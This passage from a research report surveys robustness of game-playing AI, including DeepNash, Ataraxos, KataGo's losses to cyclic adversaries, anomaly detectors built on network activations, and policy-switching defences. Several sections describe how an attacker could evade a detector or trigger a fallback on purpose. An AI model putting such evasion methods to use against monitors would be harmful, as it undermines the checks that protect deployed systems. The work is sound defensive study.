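### How a penalty stops the circling

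DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses a method called regularised Nash dynamics. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy and penalise each player for departing from it.
2. Let self-play continue under the changed rewards until the policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference, and start again.

If a player chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*) and the opponent chooses *b* with probability σ(*b*), the player's reward becomes

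game reward − η log[π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*)] + η log[σ(*b*) / σ_ref(*b*)],

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The last term gives the player whatever the opponent's penalty costs, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what the penalty does. Suppose an agent trains without the penalty against a copy of itself, and the probability of each move grows at a rate equal to its expected payoff minus the policy's average payoff. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the growth rates are *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. The product is largest, about 0.037, at the equilibrium, where all three probabilities are equal. A policy that starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a product of 0.030, so it circles the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

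Adding a penalty with η = 0.2 and uniform play as the reference lowers the score of moves the agent plays more than a third of the time and raises the score of the others. At the same starting point, the growth rates become −0.17 for rock, +0.33 for paper and −0.08 for scissors. They now add up to 0.08, so the product rises and the policy spirals inwards. The sum stays positive until all three moves are equally likely. The pull towards the centre in the disc game had the same effect.

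This example is unusually easy because the reference is already the equilibrium. With any other reference, the penalty makes the policy converge to something other than the equilibrium, so the third step is needed. In the next table, the reference for both players starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, again with η = 0.2.

| Round | Reference (rock / paper / scissors) | Where play settles | Exploitability after the round |
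|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.500 / 0.300 / 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.500 / 0.300 / 0.200 | 0.326 / 0.386 / 0.288 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.326 / 0.386 / 0.288 | 0.315 / 0.346 / 0.338 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.315 / 0.346 / 0.338 | 0.330 / 0.331 / 0.339 | 0.009 |

Near the equilibrium, each round removes about two thirds of the remaining distance. With η = 1, it would remove only about 13%, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. But a stronger penalty also makes play settle faster within each round.

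*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under a common family of learning rules, players' policies keep returning close to where they started in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. A suitable change to the rewards makes learning converge, and repeated changes can take it exactly to an equilibrium. Unlike fictitious play or CFR, the method doesn't need to average policies over training, so a developer can deploy the latest one.

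### DeepNash

DeepNash applied these steps with a neural network, so the proof does not fully cover it. It moved the reference after a fixed number of training steps, 10,000 at first and later 100,000, whether or not play had settled. Training used 1,024 of Google's tensor processing units.

The network gave every legal move, including obvious blunders, some probability. An opponent who knew this could avoid fights, make harmless moves and wait for a blunder. An agent with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore trained and ran the agent with a rule that removes moves whose probability is below 3%. Removing too many moves would make the agent predictable, which an attacker could also exploit.

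DeepNash's developers added two more rules after watching the agent play people. One tracks what an opponent's failure to attack reveals about a piece. The other looks two steps ahead for clear mistakes, and it changed fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on the games website Gravon. Neither rule significantly improved results against a version of DeepNash without it. Copies of the agent apparently didn't punish these mistakes, so playing against them was a poor way to find the mistakes.

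On Gravon, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games in April 2022 and reached third place in both the yearly and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs. Perolat and colleagues say it converges to an approximate equilibrium and is robust to opponents who try to exploit it. However, they did not measure its exploitability or train an adversary against it. They say computing a best response during training is intractable in Stratego, but training an attacker could still have provided a lower bound on exploitability.

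Sokota and colleagues question how much the Gravon games show. Most top players had left the site by then. DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable exploit. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. DeepMind later told Sokota and colleagues that the program's code no longer worked, so it may never be tested against a new adversary.

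### Simpler methods with measured exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues included regularised Nash dynamics in their 2025 comparison of seven methods by exact exploitability. They tried 50 settings of each method in every game. Three of the methods were general-purpose ones that improve a policy by following the gradient of its expected reward. They include PPO, the algorithm behind the humanoid attacks, and magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy π to maximise

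expected value − α × distance(π, reference) − (1/η) × distance(π, previous policy).

Here η is a step size instead of a penalty strength. The first penalty damps the circling, as in DeepNash, and the second prevents large jumps. PPO's bonus for random play and its limit on the size of updates have much the same effects, respectively.

None of the specialised methods outperformed these three. Regularised Nash dynamics matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER, which is based on CFR, was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in three games. In a version of Hex with hidden moves, some of its settings found an equilibrium only with some random seeds. These results suggest that the penalty and the small updates matter more than DeepNash's other components. But four of the five games are hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, and Rudolph and colleagues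 don't expect the ranking to hold in every game.

### A superhuman Stratego program

Sokota and colleagues used the simpler approach in Ataraxos, a Stratego program. The reference for choosing moves stays fixed at random play, while training gradually weakens the penalty and makes smaller updates. Weakening the penalty too quickly brought fast early progress but made play too predictable and often easy to exploit.

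Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each possible move for 40 turns under a range of these guesses. It then adjusts its usual policy towards the moves that did best, with a penalty for straying too far from that policy. Without this penalty, its Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. The search simulates both players with Ataraxos's own network, and Sokota and colleagues explain that without the penalty it overfitted to quirks of that network that other opponents didn't share.

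| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Main test against people | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Niemeijer has won four world championships, and his match was designed to let him look for weaknesses. It lasted three weeks, he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. His match is stronger evidence of robustness than DeepNash's anonymous games. Still, 20 games are few compared with the millions of training steps a learned attacker would get. In Go, Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying a trained adversary's games, so a strong player's failure to find an exploit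 without such help doesn't show that none exists.

Sokota and colleagues also played 22 checkpoints from training against one another, and the later ones generally won. This is evidence against obvious cycling, but the test included only strategies that Ataraxos produced itself. The other Stratego evaluations they describe are matches against people and existing programs. Their code is public and training is inexpensive, so an outside group could train its own copy and spend several times as much on attacking it.

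Plain self-play has since succeeded in another game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time strategy game, trained in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial. The deployed version used a running average of the network's weights, which consistently played better than the latest weights. These results measure the agent's strength against people, so they don't establish how exploitable it is.

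### Would equilibrium training have prevented the Go failures?

An equilibrium policy for Go would win at least half its games against any opponent if it played both colours equally often. KataGo lost 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary, so it was far from equilibrium. If the cause was a learning rule that fails to converge, a rule that does converge might have fixed the weakness before anyone found the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying DeepNash's method. No published experiment appears to have trained a strong Go program this way and then attacked it.

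There are reasons to doubt that it would be enough. The penalty is meant to stop circling, which is hard to avoid in games with hidden information. In Go, where both players see everything, exact best responses would not circle forever even without a penalty. The nine rounds of attack and defence also showed no cycle, since newer victims could generally still beat older adversaries. KataGo's problem was that its network misjudged rings of stones, which rarely came up in self-play.

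A pull towards random play would make unusual positions somewhat more common, but a cyclic attack takes a long series of coordinated moves. If the policy played each of 20 particular moves 1% of the time, it would produce that sequence about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Many different sequences lead to a ring, so a ring would appear more often than that, but occasional random moves are still a poor substitute for an opponent that is trying to build one.

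Even a method with a sound convergence proof depends on the accuracy of its network. DeepStack, a program that beat professionals at no-limit poker, combines CFR with learned estimates of how good later positions are. A theorem in *DeepStack* (2017) bounds its exploitability by

(*d* + 1)*k* / √*T* + (2*d* + 1)*j*ε,

where *d* is the number of times it repeats its calculation during a game, *T* is the number of rounds of CFR each time, ε is the largest error in the estimates, and *k* and *j* depend on the game. More computation shrinks the first term but not the second. With *d* = 4, the second term is 9*j*ε, however long the program thinks.

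The theorem doesn't apply to KataGo, but it shows why misjudging one kind of position can matter so much. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% a few moves before it lost, which is close to the largest possible error. Even if its average error over ordinary games were tiny, an attacker could steer every game towards the positions it misjudges. CFR+ avoided this problem in limit hold'em by storing a separate strategy for every information state, so it didn't have to generalise from familiar positions to unfamiliar ones.

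Researchers could test the idea on a 13-by-13 board by training two Go programs with the same network and compute, but using a penalty for only one. They would then train new adversaries against both. If the penalised program took much more compute to beat, failure to converge would be a likely cause of the original weakness. If both lost to rings equally easily, better coverage of unusual positions would be a more promising remedy.

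## Detecting an adversarial opponent and switching policy

Fine-tuning changes how an agent plays against every opponent, and it made the humanoid runner lose more often to normal blockers. A developer could instead keep the original policy, monitor the opponent during play, and switch to a fallback policy when the opponent looks adversarial. This works only if the detector reacts in time and the attacker cannot exploit the switch.

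### Unusual activity in the victim's network

An adversary that confuses its victim may be detectable from the victim network's activations, which are the outputs of its internal units. To check, Gleave and colleagues recorded activations in the humanoid and ant games over 20,000 timesteps against each opponent. The recorded units form two layers of 64, so each timestep gives a list of 128 numbers.

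They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations produced by one normal opponent. The model describes the data as 20 overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, shape and weight, and gives any new list of activations *h* a likelihood of

*w*₁*N*₁(*h*) + *w*₂*N*₂(*h*) + … + *w*₂₀*N*₂₀(*h*),

where *N*ₖ is the bell-shaped density of cloud *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. Activations far from every cloud get a low likelihood. Gleave and colleagues tried between 5 and 80 clouds and chose 20 mainly because that number fitted held-out data best for most victims.

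The adversaries produced the least likely activations of all the opponents. An opponent that moved at random came close, although it almost never won in *You Shall Not Pass* or *Sumo Humans*, so unusual activations do not necessarily mean that an opponent is dangerous. Activations against other normal opponents were usually about as likely as those in held-out data from the first normal opponent. In *Sumo Humans*, however, they were as unlikely as those against the random opponent, so a detector that flagged random play there would also flag unfamiliar normal opponents.

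Fitting the model to many normal opponents should reduce such false alarms, but it also broadens what counts as normal, which makes an adversary harder to detect. Gleave and colleagues compared average likelihoods and did not set an alarm threshold, so their results do not include a hit rate or false-alarm rate.

### Blinding the runner

The same study contains a possible fallback policy. Gleave and colleagues "masked" some victims by replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position, leaving the victim's network unchanged. The masked runner in *You Shall Not Pass* did much worse against a normal blocker but beat the adversary in 99% of games.

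Free information can never reduce an ideal Bayesian reasoner's expected payoff, because the reasoner can always ignore it. But the runner had learned to react to its opponent's position and could not ignore that position when it became misleading.

Suppose the runner chooses at random before each game whether to play blind, and does so with probability *m*. The normal blocker then wins 47 + 31*m* percent of games, and the adversary wins 86 − 85*m* percent. These win rates are equal at *m* = 39/116, about 34%, where each blocker wins about 57% of games.

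A detector can do better because it blinds the runner mainly when that helps. Suppose it recognises the adversary in 90% of games, raises a false alarm in 5% of games against the normal blocker, and always decides before the first move. The blockers' win rates are then

normal blocker: 0.95 × 47 + 0.05 × 78 = 49%,

adversary: 0.10 × 86 + 0.90 × 1 = 10%.

| Winner | Sighted runner | Blind runner | Blind in 34% of games | Immediate detector |
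|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% | 57% | 49% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% | 57% | 10% |

Dual fine-tuning gave 57% and about 10%, so this detector would protect the runner equally well against the known adversary while weakening its ordinary play much less. A runner with the detector would do better overall than the sighted runner if more than about 2% of opponents were that adversary. But the 90% and 5% figures are hypothetical, and no real detector can decide before the opponent has moved.

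### What delay costs

Suppose the switch comes too late to change the result in a fraction *d* of the games in which the detector recognises the adversary. The adversary then wins 86% of those late games, and its overall win rate is

0.10 × 86 + 0.90 × [86*d* + 1 × (1 − *d*)] = 9.5 + 76.5*d* percent.

It wins 29% of games with *d* = 0.25 and 48% with *d* = 0.5. When *d* is above about 0.63, the detector does worse against the adversary than the weighted coin does. In Go, an alarm based on KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning would often have come too late, because that estimate dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

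Lowering the alarm threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. A detector that checks 500 times in a game, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per check, raises at least one false alarm in 39% of normal games if the checks are independent. If every alarm came early enough to matter, the normal blocker would win 59% of games, slightly more than against the coin. Keeping false alarms to 5% of games would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per check.

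Combining evidence from many timesteps makes the detector more reliable but slower. Suppose unusual activations occur on 10% of timesteps against normal opponents and 40% against an adversary. Each unusual timestep multiplies the odds that the opponent is adversarial by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each ordinary one multiplies them by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Against an adversary, the odds grow a hundredfold in about 15 timesteps on average.

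An attacker who reduces the share of unusual timesteps to 15% is much harder to catch. Even a detector designed for that share would need about 376 timesteps to gather the same amount of evidence. A detector still set to 40% would, on average, accumulate evidence that the opponent was normal. An attacker might therefore interfere only occasionally, as Liu and colleagues' attacker with a limited budget does.

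### Attacking the detector and the victim together

Once the detector, ordinary policy, fallback and switching rule are fixed, together they form a single policy that depends on the history of the game. An attacker can train against this policy as it would against any other frozen victim. The calculations above use an adversary trained only against the sighted runner, so they give little evidence of how the whole system would perform against an adversary trained to beat it.

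Such an attacker could evade the detector by finding a way to win that produces ordinary activations. It could also trigger the switch on purpose. If a blocker has time to lie down until the runner switches to the blind policy, then stand up and block normally, it might win close to 78% of games, compared with 49% if it played normally throughout. Allowing the runner to switch back would not necessarily help, because the blocker could lie down again.

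The blind runner may have worse weaknesses than this. Nobody trained the 86% adversary to beat it, and an opponent can trip a runner that cannot see it. The adversaries that beat the fine-tuned runners already won by tripping them. A developer should therefore train a new adversary against the blind runner alone, since an attacker that can easily trigger the switch to this fallback will be able to exploit any of its weaknesses.

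A fallback for Go has the same problem. The original cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, so switching from KataGo to Leela Zero would have stopped most of its attacks. But Kellin Pelrine also learned to beat Leela Zero with the cyclic strategy, and a program that takes over mid-game may start from a position that is already lost.

Agents designed to exploit weak opponents usually start with a safe policy and depart from it only when the opponent seems to have a weakness. This approach can limit the damage from a mistaken or manipulated switch. For example, *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, a 2023 paper on testing whether an opponent follows a given strategy, recommends continuing to play the equilibrium if early games reveal no clear weakness.

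### Restricted Nash response

A best response to a predicted opponent can fail badly if the prediction is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) instead assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. For example, a developer might expect a new version of a poker program to play 75% of its hands like the old version. The agent's policy in an equilibrium of this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

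The rock-paper-scissors player with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can serve as the predicted opponent. The best response to it is to play paper every time.

| Assumed probability *p* | Response (rock / paper / scissors) | Average win if the prediction is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 5/6 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 5/6 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 1 |

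The middle response gives up less than half the possible winnings and removes two thirds of the risk. A mix of uniform play and constant paper with the same exploitability would win only 0.10.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same exploitability or less can win more against the predicted opponent. Write σ for the restricted Nash response, *m* for the predicted policy and ε for σ's exploitability. In the modified game, σ earns

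*p* × u(σ, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(V − ε),

because the unpredictable part of the opponent is a best response to σ. Any other policy σ′ with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least

*p* × u(σ′, *m*) + (1 − *p*)(V − ε)

against this same opponent. Since σ is itself a best response to that opponent, u(σ, *m*) must be at least as large as u(σ′, *m*).

They tested the method in limit Texas hold'em against several existing programs. They built ordinary best responses from records of each program's play, typically 5 million hands, and chose *p* so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. A60 and A80 are highly exploitable programs, and PsOpti4 is an early program that plays close to equilibrium.

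| Policy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −442 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −17 | 78 |
| Best response to A80 | −557 | 1,048 | −312 | −148 |
| Restricted response to A80 | 22 | 293 | −7 | 46 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | 93 | 41 | 36 | 56 |

The ordinary best responses won far more from their targets but lost heavily to other programs. The best response to A80 even lost to A60, a very weak player. The restricted responses won much less from their targets than was possible, but they also lost much less to other programs.

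Johanson and colleagues also built a player that chose among four responses according to how much each had won so far. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs it had not been prepared for, the version with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium policy, while the version with ordinary best responses did poorly. Neither opponent had trained against the switching player, so the matches did not test whether an attacker could manipulate its choices.

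The guarantee requires solving the modified game, so Johanson and colleagues had to use a simplified version of hold'em with about 6.45 billion states. They caution that exploitability in the full game may differ. A similar method for the humanoid runner would train it against the known adversary in some games and against a continually improving attacker in the rest. Dual fine-tuning had no improving attacker, since both of its opponents were fixed.

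### Safe exploitation

A restricted Nash response accepts a limited risk from the start. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) developed methods that risk only what the opponent has already given away. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, then disproved this themselves.

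The opponent gives the agent a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium policies. The agent keeps a running total, *k*, which starts at zero. After each game, the total changes to

*k* + expected payoff against the opponent's observed play − V.

If the opponent's hidden information leaves part of its strategy unknown, the calculation uses the worst case for the agent. The agent plays its intended exploiting policy only if that policy's exploitability is at most *k*. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium policy.

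Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, resigning, which always loses one point. An agent playing uniformly gains a gift of 1 when its opponent resigns. If the agent suspects that the opponent favours rock, it can now play paper once, because paper's exploitability is also 1. If the opponent was only pretending to be weak and plays scissors, the agent loses only the point it gained, so the attacker gains nothing overall by deliberately triggering the switch.

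This protects the agent's expected total over a match of any length. But it requires an exact equilibrium, and the version described here also requires the opponent's private information to be revealed after each game. Some games also have no gifts. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every strategy scores zero on average against uniform play, so an agent can never exploit its opponent without risking a loss.

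Jeary and Turrini adapt the method to games in which only an approximate equilibrium is available. They replace V with the worst average payoff of the agent's starting policy. For the policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is −0.3. If the opponent plays rock twice, the policy averages 0.1 per game, so *k* rises by 0.4 each time, to 0.8. Playing paper could lose 1, which is 0.7 worse than the starting policy's worst average. Because 0.7 is less than *k*, the agent can play paper. If the opponent then plays scissors, the agent's expected total is 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, still above the guaranteed minimum of −0.9 for three games.

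The guarantee is weak if the starting policy can be badly exploited. The first cyclic adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games, so a guarantee of doing no worse than KataGo's worst case would be almost useless. The method also needs exact best responses, which are available in the simplified forms of poker on which Jeary and Turrini tested it.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that most earlier methods provide safety or robust exploitation, but not both. It proposes a different definition of safety for agents that adapt during play.

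### Recognising an opponent from past games

Bayesian policy reuse keeps a library of policies and records how well each does against different types of opponent. After every game, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type from the result, then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. With the sighted and blind runners as its library, it would choose the blind runner when the probability of facing the adversary exceeds 31/116, or about 27%. If that probability starts at 10%, one loss with the sighted runner raises it to 17% and a second raises it to just over 27%, so the blind runner plays the third game. A win in that game raises the probability to 63%, while a loss lowers it below 1%.

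An attacker that knows the library and the starting probabilities can do the same calculation. It can lie down when it expects a sighted runner, winning 86% of those games, and stand up when it expects a blind one, winning 78%. The weighted coin would limit both styles of play to 57% if the attacker could not tell during a game whether the runner was blind. Ignoring the evidence and choosing at random can therefore be safer than using the evidence in a way the attacker can predict.

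Several methods try to detect when an opponent changes strategy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes one called BPR+, which treats a fall in performance as a sign of change and stores what it has learned in case the old strategy returns. Another, DriftER, predicts the opponent's actions and monitors its error rate. It is guaranteed to detect a switch with high probability, but it assumes the opponent keeps the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn a model of it.

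*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) extends policy reuse to opponents that reason about the agent's own choices. Its algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, has theoretical guarantees for detecting the opponent's strategy and can learn a new response to an unfamiliar one. However, it handles only two-player games, and a new adversary can keep winning while it learns a response.

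*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found in experiments that detection became less accurate when the opponent changed policy quickly. The agent needed several episodes to recognise a change, by which time the opponent might have changed again. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) aims to react faster by monitoring prediction errors during play and switching to the response for the most probable opponent. Its method assumes that the opponent's policy comes from a fixed, known set, which would not include the policy of a new adversary.

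### Detection and switching in recent work

Recognising opponents remains difficult even without deception. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods can fail against an opponent whose strategy never changes. *StratFormer* (2026) trains an agent to adapt to its opponent in a small poker game. Its evaluation tests whether the agent can exploit opponents that deviate from equilibrium to different degrees. An adversary that hides its weaknesses until the agent adapts would be a harder test.

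*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, lists detection as a class of defence. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) found that retraining did not stop its attacks on teams of agents with limited views of the game. It suggests using several policies and varying either which one is chosen or when the switch happens. Variety alone may not be enough, since Guo and colleagues' humanoid attack still worked when the victim chose one of two policies at random.

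Peng and colleagues mention detection of adversarial inputs in their 2025 study of neutral bystanders, but the results they discuss are for retraining, PATROL and CAMP, a noise-based defence that had no effect on the attacks. They object that PATROL requires advance knowledge of the attacker's agent. A detector trained only on known adversaries would have a similar limitation.

It is unclear whether anyone has trained an adversary against a game-playing agent and its detector together. In such an experiment, the adversary would learn from games against the complete system, including any memory the system carries from one game to the next. Comparing the result with attacks on the ordinary policy and the fallback policy separately would show whether switching adds protection.

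### Remembering defeats and updating the victim

A defence that recognises a repeated attack can save the games it lost and train on them, as well as choose from an existing library. The victim would then keep learning during an attack, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, so the attacker would no longer have a frozen target.

The agent's confidence could help identify which games to save. If KataGo's estimates were accurate, it would lose at most 1% of games after first reaching a 99% chance of winning. The probability of two such losses in three games would then be about 3 in 10,000. Noticing this pattern would come too late for those games, but it could draw attention to the attack before the opponent had used it hundreds of times.

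Fixing a weakness quickly increases the compute an attacker spends per win. The large-ring adversary took 293 additional GPU-days to train and won 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If the developers fixed the weakness after 100 games, the attacker would have spent about 3.9 GPU-days per win. If they fixed it after 10,000 games, that figure would fall to about 0.04. A few losses may be acceptable in a board game but not in a safety-critical system.

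Updating the agent also lets the attacker influence its training, for example by playing many games that teach it to expect one attack and then switching to another. Training only on recent defeats could also cause forgetting, as single fine-tuning did. If developers validate every update before releasing it, the attacker can keep exploiting the old version in the meantime.

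## How much it costs to cover a game's strategies

Fixing weaknesses as attackers find them makes an agent safe only if the weaknesses run out or take too many resources to find. The table shows the resources used to train an adversary in each game and how each defence affected ordinary play. The Go figures come from Tseng and colleagues, and those for Laser Tag and Simple Push from Czempin and Gleave. The other rows use the humanoid, RoboSumo and poker results given earlier.

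| Game | Defence | Attacker's compute, as a share of the victim's | Fresh adversary's result | Effect on ordinary play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | Dual fine-tuning | Under 3% | Won at least as often as the first adversary (86%) | Normal blocker's wins rose from 48% to 57% |
| Laser Tag | 80 training opponents | Up to 2.5% | Ahead on average | Not reported |
| Simple Push | 2 training opponents | 67% | Slightly ahead | Within 3% of self-play, against training partners |
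| RoboSumo | Attacker with a faster learning rate | 67% | Scored 0.50, compared with 0.90 against an undefended victim | Not reported |
| Go, June 2022 network | None | 10% | Won 97% at 4,096 visits | – |
| Go, May 2024 network | Training games that start from known attacks | 9% | Won 75% at 4,096 visits | Probably very small |
| Go, v9 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | Won 59% at 4,096 visits | Lost 66% of games to the undefended network |
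| Go, v9 | The same | 9% | Won 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | The same |
| Go, transformer | Different network design | 467% | Won 78% at 65,536 visits | Weaker than a convolutional network with equal search |
| Limit hold'em | CFR+ | None (exact best response) | Won 0.001 big blinds per hand | Wins less from weak players than an exploiter would |

AlphaStar, DeepNash and Ataraxos are missing because their developers did not report testing them against a fresh adversary. PATROL's humanoids resisted two kinds of fresh adversary better than self-play agents did, and training them took about 1.7 times as long in *You Shall Not Pass*.

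### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The first four rows are in timesteps, which ignore how long each step takes to compute, while the Go rows are in GPU-days. The unit can change the result a lot. The transformer's adversary used 467% as many GPU-days as its victim but only 134% as many training steps, probably because the adversary also had to run the victim's search in every training game.

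The Go percentages include the training of the model that each adversary started from. With that training included, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took more training (9%) than the gift adversary (6%). If we count only new training, it took less (0.7% compared with 5%).

These percentages also depend on what counts as the victim's training. Most of v9's 28,296 GPU-days went into the original KataGo network, and hardening it added about 6,600. The stalling adversary's total compute was 9% of v9's total but 37% of the compute used for hardening. The 67% figure for RoboSumo excludes the attacker that trained alongside the victim, whereas the Laser Tag and Simple Push figures include all the training opponents.

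Another way to judge a defence is by how much work it adds for the attacker. In Laser Tag, using 80 opponents added 2 billion timesteps to the defence and at most about 15 million to the attack. The defender therefore needed more than 130 extra timesteps for each one it added to the attack.

### Counting strategies

A strategy specifies what to do in every situation a player might reach, so each possible reply by the opponent multiplies the number of strategies. Suppose two players take turns choosing between two options, and the same player moves first and last.

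| Moves by the first player | Ways the game can go | Strategies for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 128 |
| 4 | 128 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 512 | About 2.1 billion |

With two moves, the player picks one of two openings and then one of two follow-ups for each of the opponent's two replies, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. With three moves, each reply to the opening leads to a two-move game with 8 strategies, which makes 2 × 8 × 8 = 128.

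In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) count strategies for noughts and crosses in this way and get about 10¹²⁴ for the first player, 10⁴⁴³ for the second, and 10⁵⁶⁷ for someone who plays both roles. Yet perfect play ends in a draw, so a player needs only one good strategy among these to be unexploitable. Many of the others differ only in ways that never affect the result.

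A defender may need to train against far fewer opponents than the game has strategies. Czempin and Gleave consider it an open question how the number of training opponents must grow with the game's complexity. If it grew with the number of possible states, their defence would scale badly, because a larger game would need more opponents and each would take longer to train. They think the number more likely depends on how many broad strategies a game has. Some simple matrix games have many, while some visually complex video games have only a handful that make sense.

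If two attacks count as the same weakness whenever a single fix stops both, the number of weaknesses depends on the victim as well as the game. A person who learns to stop one cyclic attack in Go can stop nearly all of them, so for people these attacks are one weakness. They were several for v9, which had to learn a new defence when the details changed.

A round of attack and defence in Go took about 600 GPU-days on average. If every round removed one weakness for good, removing ten would take 6,000 GPU-days, or 28% of the training compute of KataGo's June 2022 network. Removing a hundred would take almost three times that network's training compute. Nobody knows how many weaknesses KataGo has, or whether a round of training removes one completely.

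### How many rounds double oracle can need

Double oracle adds at least one new strategy in every round until it reaches an equilibrium, so it never needs more rounds than there are strategies. In some games it needs nearly that many. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) begins with a guessing game in which one player writes a string of *k* binary digits and the other wins only by guessing the whole string. The writer has to use all 2ᵏ strings equally often, since leaving any out would make the others easier to guess. Double oracle therefore has to add every string, and there are more than a million strings when *k* is 20.

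An approximate equilibrium is easy to reach in this example, which makes it less discouraging than it looks. After about 200 rounds, each player has the same 100 strings, and the guesser wins 1% of the time. The writer could reduce that to zero by choosing a new string, but would gain only one percentage point.

The next example lacks this consolation. Two players each choose a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. A player who chooses *n* − 1 never loses, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. Suppose both populations start with 0. The best response is 1, because it wins two points and any larger number wins only one. The equilibrium of the enlarged table is always to play 1, and the best response to that is 2. The method adds one number per round, and its exploitability stays at 2, the maximum,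 until it adds the last number.

If the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, the number of positions in the game grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Twenty digits give 1,048,576 numbers, and double oracle has to add all of them to its set of strategies. Even if it starts from random numbers, it still needs a number of rounds proportional to *n*.

This game has no cycles, since a larger number always beats a smaller one, and its equilibrium uses a single strategy. The method makes real progress but can take far too long, because each best response is only slightly better than the last. The nine rounds in Go looked somewhat similar, with each adversary winning through a small variation on the same attack.

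Zhang and Sandholm built these games to be difficult. In games where each position can be reached in only one way, as in poker, their zero-sum example works only if every tie between equally good choices goes against the algorithm. It also fails if the algorithm adds a strategy only when it improves the score by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play, even in enormous games. But strong play is a weaker standard than low exploitability. Choosing different weights for the mixture does not remove the problem in general, according to the 2026 proof that accompanied Global PSRO.

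### Games as spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind propose that the games people enjoy share a geometry that limits how many opponents an agent needs. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle. It narrows toward the bottom because losing to everyone takes a kind of skill, and toward the upper tip because few styles of play survive among the best players.

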